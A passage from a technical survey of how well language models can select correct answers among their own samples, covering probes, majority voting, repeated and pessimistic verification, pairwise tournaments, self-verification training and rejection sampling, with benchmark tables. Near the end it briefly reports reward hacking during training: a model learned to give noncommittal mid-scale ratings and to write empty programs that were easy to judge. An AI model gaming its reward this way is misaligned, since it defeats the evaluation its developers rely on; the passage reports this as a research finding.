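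| Dataset | One sample | Probe | Majority vote | pass@32 | Recovered by probe | Recovered by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% | 33% | 28% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% | 27% | 22% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% | 7% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% | 4% | 6% |

On TriviaQA, the gap between coverage and the probe's accuracy grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 with 32. Between 16 and 32 samples, coverage rose by almost two points while the probe's accuracy stayed at 77.8%. The choice of layer mattered little, since the best and worst of the model's 40 layers differed by only three points on TriviaQA.

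As with Landesberg's judge, the reason is that the probe mostly detected which questions the model could answer. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B, which corresponds to recovering about 30% of the available gain with two samples. The result was similar for Ministral-3-8B, the other model in the study.

This is evidence against a large store of hidden knowledge that a simple probe can read, but it does not rule one out. The training set had about one answer per question, so the probe learned from answers to different questions and rarely saw a right and a wrong answer to the same one. A probe trained on such pairs might select better. Xi and colleagues also describe conflicting earlier findings. Gekhman and colleagues argued that models hold more factual knowledge than they express, while Servedio and colleagues found that a model's internal states only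 weakly indicated which of its responses were correct.

Trivia is also an unfavourable test of selection, since verification tends to add little on factual questions. Song and colleagues found a generation-verification gap below one point for all four Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, another factual dataset. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where a model can check a solution against the rules, the 72B model solved 8.8% and filtering added 17 points, though the smaller models gained nothing. The probe's poor results on trivia therefore may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

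Direct comparison sometimes draws out relevant information that a model's scores leave out. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of responses, including 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally although the reference scores differed. It agreed with the reference on 78.5% of these. Over all 7,000 pairs in the test, direct comparison raised the share of the available gain recovered from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs included an obviously unhelpful response. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four responses to each of 100 prompts, it recovered 12% of the gain, against 26% with separate scores.

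At the other extreme, correct answers can be common while the samples contain no information about which answers are wrong. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a constructed example in which a model proposes ten actions equally often and exactly one is bad. Nine in ten proposals are sound, but the samples look the same whichever action is bad, so drawing more samples would not reveal the bad one.

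A low recovered share can show that a particular procedure missed many correct answers, but not that the model was unable to recognise them. GPT-5 could often choose between responses that it had scored equally. With 32 samples, the verifier with three score levels recovers −6% or 48%, depending on the selection rule. Some of the correct samples may also be lucky guesses, so not everything a selector missed can be counted as hidden knowledge. If guesses made up half of the TriviaQA headroom and the probe's whole gain came from the other half, the probe would have recovered about two thirds of what the model could recognise, instead of one third.

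## Whether better verification procedures raise the limit

GPT-5 could often pick the better of two responses that it had scored equally, so a plateau may come from how the model is asked to judge rather than from the model itself. If so, a better procedure should raise the limit by making acceptance more informative, which means a higher ratio τ/f or, for top-score selection, a steeper start to the ROC curve. Other improvements can look similar on a graph. A procedure may reach the same limit with fewer samples, or it may raise the single-sample accuracy p, which lifts the whole curve even though the model judges no better.

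### Two hundred solutions with fifty checks each

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* provides the strongest evidence that how a model is asked to verify its samples matters. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the procedure from the opening AIME example to whole benchmarks. When the top solutions were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs, a hundred times per pair. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly on MATH, one of the two 2024 AIME exams, and two parts of LiveBench, a collection of recent test questions.

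| | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 200 | 140 | 15 |
| One sample | 426 | 104 | 63 | 1 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 460 | 118 | 75 | 4 |
| Highest score, no comparisons | 457 | 125 | 94 | 7 |
| Highest score, with comparisons | 467 | 135 | 97 | 8 |
| At least one of 200 correct | 495 | 164 | 137 | 11 |

By these counts, the full procedure recovered 59% of the headroom on MATH, 52% on LiveBench Math, 46% on LiveBench Reasoning and 70% on AIME. Majority voting recovered 49%, 23%, 16% and 30%, respectively. Voting over 1,000 samples did no better than voting over 200, except on LiveBench Math, where it got two more questions right.

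Zhao and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of solutions by repeatedly drawing smaller random subsets of the 200 solutions. They checked each solution fifty times and did not compare solutions with each other. On AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, their method's accuracy kept rising with more solutions after majority voting had levelled off. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50. They concluded that their method had not reached its limit at 200 samples.

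Each total comes from a single run, and the AIME result is based on fifteen questions. The 22-question lead over majority voting on LiveBench Reasoning is more convincing. An AIME question took about 130 million output tokens, or $650 at the prices of the time.

The limit also depends on which model does the checking. When the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash checked the Pro model's solutions by the same method, the totals fell to 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math, 84 on LiveBench Reasoning and 7 on AIME. The MATH result was slightly worse than voting, which needs no verifier.

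### How a larger pool can make selection easier

Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose with pool size on questions for which the pool contained a correct answer, even though a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that might earn a high score. They left out questions that majority voting already got right and those on which fifty samples would almost certainly be all correct or all wrong. They call the rise "implicit scaling" and explain it by differences in quality among correct solutions. Some reach the right answer with a gap in the argument, while others are rigorous and easy to check, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a rigorous one.

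The ceiling formula for accept/reject selection cannot account for this effect, because it assumes that every correct answer to a question has the same chance of acceptance at every pool size. The effect can occur with top-score selection, because a larger pool makes the selection stricter.

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time. Of its correct solutions, 20% are rigorous and score high, and the rest score medium. Of its wrong solutions, 40% score medium and the rest score low. The table compares top-score selection with accept/reject selection that accepts medium and high scores.

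| Samples | Pool contains a correct answer | Top-score accuracy | Top-score accuracy when the pool contains a correct answer | Accept/reject accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 23.0% | 66.8% | 19.9% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 40.8% | 50.1% | 21.7% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 77.6% | 21.7% |
| 200 | 100% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 21.7% |

The fourth column falls at first, as expected when wrong solutions accumulate. It then rises because the pool more often contains a rigorous solution that scores higher than every wrong one. With the same scores, accept/reject selection levels off at 21.7%.

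Implicit scaling is therefore compatible with the earlier results on ROC curves. In this example the curve starts above the origin, so the limit is 100%. Implicit scaling depends on correct solutions getting the highest scores. When flawed solutions get them, as in the declines described earlier, a larger pool makes selection worse. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that Gemini mostly gave its highest scores to correct solutions, at least with up to 200 samples and 50 checks per solution.

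### Averaging and voting over repeated verdicts

The number of checks per solution matters more when there are many solutions. In the AIME example, eleven solutions gave the wrong answer 6 and scored 0.76. If each has a 76% chance of passing any one check, then with five checks per solution there is a 96% chance that at least one of the eleven passes all five. With fifty checks per solution, the chance that any of them passes 49 or more is about one in 5,000. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the largest gains came from increasing solutions and checks together.

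Averaging several verdicts on each solution reduces random variation in the scores but doesn't change which solutions the model tends to approve. If a wrong solution has the highest chance of a favourable verdict, more checks make it more likely to be selected. Averaging can therefore raise the accuracy limit of top-score selection above that of a single verdict, but only up to the accuracy of choosing the solution with the highest expected score.

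A majority vote over verdicts discards more information, because it turns averages of 0.76 and 0.98 into the same acceptance. It pushes an answer's acceptance rate towards 0% if the answer's chance of being accepted on a single call is below one half, and towards 100% if it is above. In the first worked example (p = 0.2, τ = 0.9, f = 0.3), nine calls raise the true positive rate to 99.9% if every correct answer has the same 90% chance of being accepted on each call. The effect on the false positive rate depends on how the initial 30% arises.

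| Chance that one call accepts a wrong answer | False positive rate, majority of nine | Ceiling, one call | Ceiling, majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every wrong answer | 9.9% | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| 100% for three in ten, 0% for the others | 30.0% | 42.9% | 45.4% |
| 60% for half of them, 0% for the other half | 36.7% | 42.9% | 40.5% |

In the first row, the errors are random, and the vote removes most of them. In the last row, half of the wrong answers each pass verification more often than not, and the vote makes them even more likely to pass.

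According to Iyengar, when a model sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong, a majority vote over k calls lowers the ceiling if and only if it multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. In the last row, the false positive rate grows by a factor of 1.22 and the true positive rate by 1.11, so the ceiling falls.

Iyengar then checked the condition on the recorded verdicts of the eight judges described earlier. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. The ceiling fell on 61% of the questions, but the average ceiling stayed near 72%, and measured accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, using nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter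 and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and accuracy improved by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Each of these calls went to one of eight judges chosen at random, so the experiment does not show what happens when one model repeats its own verdict. Different judges can correct one another's individual mistakes, but repeating one model's verdict can remove only the variation between its runs. Self-verification would probably gain less on GPQA with the same number of calls.

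A verification benchmark by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence on repeated verification by a single model. Other models judged solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked from cases left over from the group's search experiments. Using the majority of five verdicts instead of one raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of wrong solutions from 77.5% to 82.5% but barely changed its acceptance of correct ones, from 89.6% to 90.3%, which lowers the ceiling by Iyengar's condition. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoner, accepted all the correct solutions either way, and five verdicts reduced its acceptance of wrong ones from 31.2% to 20.6%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only a few dozen solutions of each kind, so the change for Claude may amount to two or three solutions.

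Even when extra verification calls raise the limit, they use compute that could have generated more candidates. Iyengar counted a judge's call the same as a new answer against the compute budget and compared fixed rules with the best plan in hindsight. On GPQA, always using nine calls lost an average of 3.8 points of accuracy across budgets, while always using one lost 2.6. On MATH-500, the losses were 1.7 points with nine calls and 0.1 with one.

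### Stricter and more detailed checks

A stricter rule accepts an answer only if every check accepts it. If errors were independent, an answer that passed enough checks would almost certainly be correct, by Aksu's rule. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The wrong answers that survive early checks are the most convincing ones, so later checks remove fewer of them. If half of all answers are correct, every correct answer passes, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, then 98.2% of the answers that pass ten checks are correct. If errors were independent, the figure would be 99.9994%.

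Wrong answers that the model always accepts set a hard limit. Suppose they make up a tenth of all wrong answers and each check accepts the other wrong answers 22% of the time, so the false positive rate for one check is 30%. If p = 0.2, each check passes a correct answer 90% of the time, and an answer must pass every check, the accuracy ceiling rises from 43% with one check to 62% with three. It then falls to 47% with ten checks and 23% with twenty, because each check rejects some correct answers but none of the always-accepted errors. Another check helps only if the correct answers that remain are more likely to pass it than the wrong ones. With a majority vote over the same verdicts, the ceiling would instead approach 71% as checks are added.

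In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the stricter rule useful for checking proofs. The verifier checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems, this lowered GPT-5-mini's acceptance of correct proofs from 91.7% to 85.0%. The published scores imply that its acceptance of wrong proofs fell from about 34% to 18%. On a question with p = 0.2, those rates would raise the ceiling from 40% to 54%. Majority voting over repeated checks made almost no difference.

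Some of the lost "correct" proofs were in fact wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed twenty that GPT-5-mini had rejected against the graders' verdict, and in ten it had found a critical error that the graders had missed. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, eighteen out of twenty rejections were unfounded. Strictness suits a model whose objections are usually sound. Like Iyengar's judges, these verifiers were checking a fixed set of solutions and not a pool of their own. (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a 2026 paper with the same all-must-accept rule, counts a rejected correct proof as a false positive, the reverse of the usage here.)

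*Heimdall* (2025) uses "pessimistic verification" for a different method, which groups solutions by final answer and favours answers that more solutions support. This resembles the filter in Best-of-Majority. The method did better than scoring each solution independently when each solution had few verdicts and when there were many solutions.

What a check involves matters as well as how many checks are run. Zhao and colleagues tested a verifier on 120 solutions to six AIME questions, with and without an instruction to rewrite each solution before checking it. Without the instruction, the verifier accepted 12% of wrong solutions instead of 7% and rejected 11% of correct ones instead of 7%. At p = 0.1, this difference would lower the ceiling of accept/reject selection from 60% to 45%. Checking pieces of a solution in separate conversations was even worse, so dividing the work does not always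 help.

*FineVerify* (2026) checks answers that a model finds by searching through documents. It splits each question into smaller ones and checks whether the evidence supports the candidate answer on each. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 67.5% with twelve and 70.0% with sixteen, while accuracy with majority voting barely changed. Accuracy with *FineVerify* was still rising at sixteen samples, so the results don't show where it would stop rising.

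Changes to the verification procedure, such as rewriting, decomposition or committing to a solution before judging, can move the ceiling because they alter the error rates. The size of the effect is limited by how well the model can recognise errors when it checks the right part of a solution.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

When a model rates solutions separately, many of them can receive the top mark. In an example from Singh and colleagues, four of sixteen programs for a problem were correct, but the model gave twelve of them 10 out of 10. It selected one that was too slow for large inputs. A side-by-side comparison with a faster program exposed the difference.

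The V1 method is a tournament in which the model compares its own solutions. It first compares random pairs until each solution has been compared at least twice. It then sorts the solutions by their results so far and uses the remaining comparisons on solutions that are close in the ranking, where the order is least certain. For sixteen solutions, it makes 16, 32 or 48 comparisons instead of comparing all 120 possible pairs.

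Each comparison's weight is the difference between the two 1-to-10 ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. A win by 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67, and a loss by 5 to 6 has a weight of 0.11. A solution with just these two results scores 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11), or 0.86. The procedure selects the solution with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tested V1 with two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and two versions of Qwen3-4B. The benchmarks were CodeContests, two releases of LiveCodeBench, the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). With sixteen candidates, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% of CodeContests problems when it rated each program separately and 73.3% with V1, a difference of twelve problems out of 165. V1 raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score from 39.4% to 46.1%. On the older LiveCodeBench release, GPT-OSS-20B gained 8.6 points and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained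 4.3. On HMMT, they gained 10.0 and 6.7 points, respectively.

V1 also helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each issue. The first candidate resolved 26.3% of the issues. Selecting a fix by rating each candidate separately raised this to 28.3%, and selecting by comparing candidates raised it to 33.3%. When judging the fixes, the model saw only the issue and the proposed changes, and could not run any code.

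Part of the advantage may come from using more calls. V1 makes up to three comparisons per solution, whereas the separate method, as described, rates each solution once. When Singh and colleagues gave both methods a total of 64 calls for generation and verification, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming benchmarks with V1 and 33% with separate ratings. But the separate method used its extra calls to generate and rate more candidates rather than to rate each one several times. Averaging several ratings per candidate would have broken many of the ties at the top of the scale, as it did for Zhao and colleagues, so the test may overstate the benefit of comparison itself.

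Zhao and colleagues isolate the effect better, because they added comparisons to scores that already averaged up to fifty verdicts. On MATH, where the top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, comparisons raised the number of correct answers from 457 to 467 and put the total ahead of majority voting. Comparisons added ten correct answers on LiveBench Math, three on LiveBench Reasoning, and one on AIME.

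Comparison still relies on the model's ability to tell which side of a disagreement is right. In Zhao and colleagues' verification benchmark, models also saw a correct and a wrong solution together and had to say which was which. GPT-4o was right 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while o1-preview was right 84.5% of the time. When the majority answer from five attempts was used, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 35% and o1-preview's rose to 92%. GPT-4.1-mini's poor results with pairs in Landesberg's study also suggest that comparison depends on the model's own judgment.

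V1 selects better from a fixed pool, so it recovers more of the headroom at sixteen candidates. Its curves cover only eight and sixteen candidates, so whether it also raises the limit is unknown. Tournament accuracy can also level off or decline if the model consistently prefers some kind of wrong solution, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

### Training a model to check its own work

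Training can improve both a model's answers and its judgments, so higher accuracy after selection doesn't show that selection improved. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen and colleagues trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Each training batch for the second version contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

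The models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the smallest judge-trained model scored 21.7% with single samples, against 20.2% for its solver-trained counterpart. The middle pair scored 29.5% and 28.5%, and the largest 38.4% and 38.9%. The largest judge-trained model also used about a quarter as much text per solution as its counterpart. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, from the smallest model to the largest.

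Training also improved the models' judgment of another model's solutions. The smallest model's verdicts were right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. For the largest model, the figures were 64.5%, 68.8% and 69.5%, so training to solve brought most of the improvement that training to judge did.

The effect on selection was much smaller. Chen and colleagues took 32 samples from the smallest model and added its verdicts to a majority vote:

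| Training | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, vote and verdicts | OlympiadBench, vote | OlympiadBench, vote and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 52.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| To solve | 54.2% | 53.0% | 23.4% | 23.6% |
| To judge | 55.2% | 56.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |

On MATH-500, training to judge raised the accuracy of the plain vote by 3.0 points, and using the verdicts added another 1.2. On OlympiadBench, the gains were 3.4 and 1.4 points. The verdicts made no difference on Minerva and corrected one problem on the 2025 AIME. Most of the gain came from better answers. The verdicts also became useful for selection, which they had not been before, but a test at one sample size can't show how far the limit moved.

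Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them, using the same programs for both tasks. The model learned to rate everything near the middle of the scale, which is never badly wrong, so they rewarded only ratings close to the correct extreme. It also learned to write empty programs that were easy to judge, so they used only pairs with at least one correct program.

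Singh and colleagues compared this jointly trained model with one trained only to write programs. Without selection, it led by 2.9 points on the older LiveCodeBench release, 2.7 on the newer one and 8.7 on CodeContests. When both models used V1 to select among sixteen programs, it led by 3.6, 1.9 and 8.9 points. Selection changed the lead by less than a point in each case, so the joint training mainly improved the model's accuracy without selection.

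In both studies, the reward came from answer keys or unit tests, so training gave the models information about correctness that they could not have obtained by judging their own answers again.

### Stopping early instead of choosing the best

The selection rule can also change without changing the model or its scores. Best-of-N draws N answers to every question, even if the first is excellent, while rejection sampling stops at the first answer whose score meets a threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave and the threshold is set so that rejection sampling draws N answers on average.

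Rejection sampling can be much more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples. If a model is right 20% of the time and the verifier is perfect, the best of four answers is correct 59% of the time. Rejection sampling that accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones is always right, but takes five samples on average. If it also accepts one in sixteen wrong answers at random, the average falls to four and its accuracy is 80%. It does better than best-of-four because it stops as soon as it accepts an answer, which leaves more samples for the runs where a correct answer comes late.

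With the yes/no verifier from the earlier examples (τ = 0.9, f = 0.3), rejection sampling reaches its ceiling of 42.9% after an average of 2.4 samples. Top-score selection reaches 38.4% with four samples and 42.4% with eight, and approaches the same ceiling. With graded scores, the two methods' limits also agree as the threshold rises. Rejection sampling therefore does not raise the limit, although it reaches it sooner.

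Their experiments on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets follow this pattern. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them, and rejection sampling could draw at most 25 samples. Rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets, but the gap disappeared at larger ones. It also outperformed best-of-n in the single-question test of Llama-3.2-3B described earlier, even though the ROC curve was partly non-concave.

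The choice of rule can change the limit if the threshold stays moderate, as with the three-score verifier described earlier. That advantage disappears if one raises the threshold to use more compute.

Rejection sampling has practical drawbacks. The number of samples varies from question to question, a user must choose the threshold in advance, and drawing answers one at a time is slower than drawing them in parallel. The budget saved by stopping early is also most useful when it can go to other questions. In Iyengar's CodeContests simulations, giving that budget to unsolved problems raised the success rate by an average of 0.56 points over a fixed plan with the same total budget.

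The limit can carry over into training. Dorner and colleagues show that if a model is rewarded whenever its answer passes a fixed verifier threshold, with a vanishingly small penalty for departing from its original behaviour, the best policy produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. Its single-sample accuracy then equals the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. The model no longer needs several attempts and a verifier to reach this accuracy, but it still gives wrong answers that the verifier would accept.
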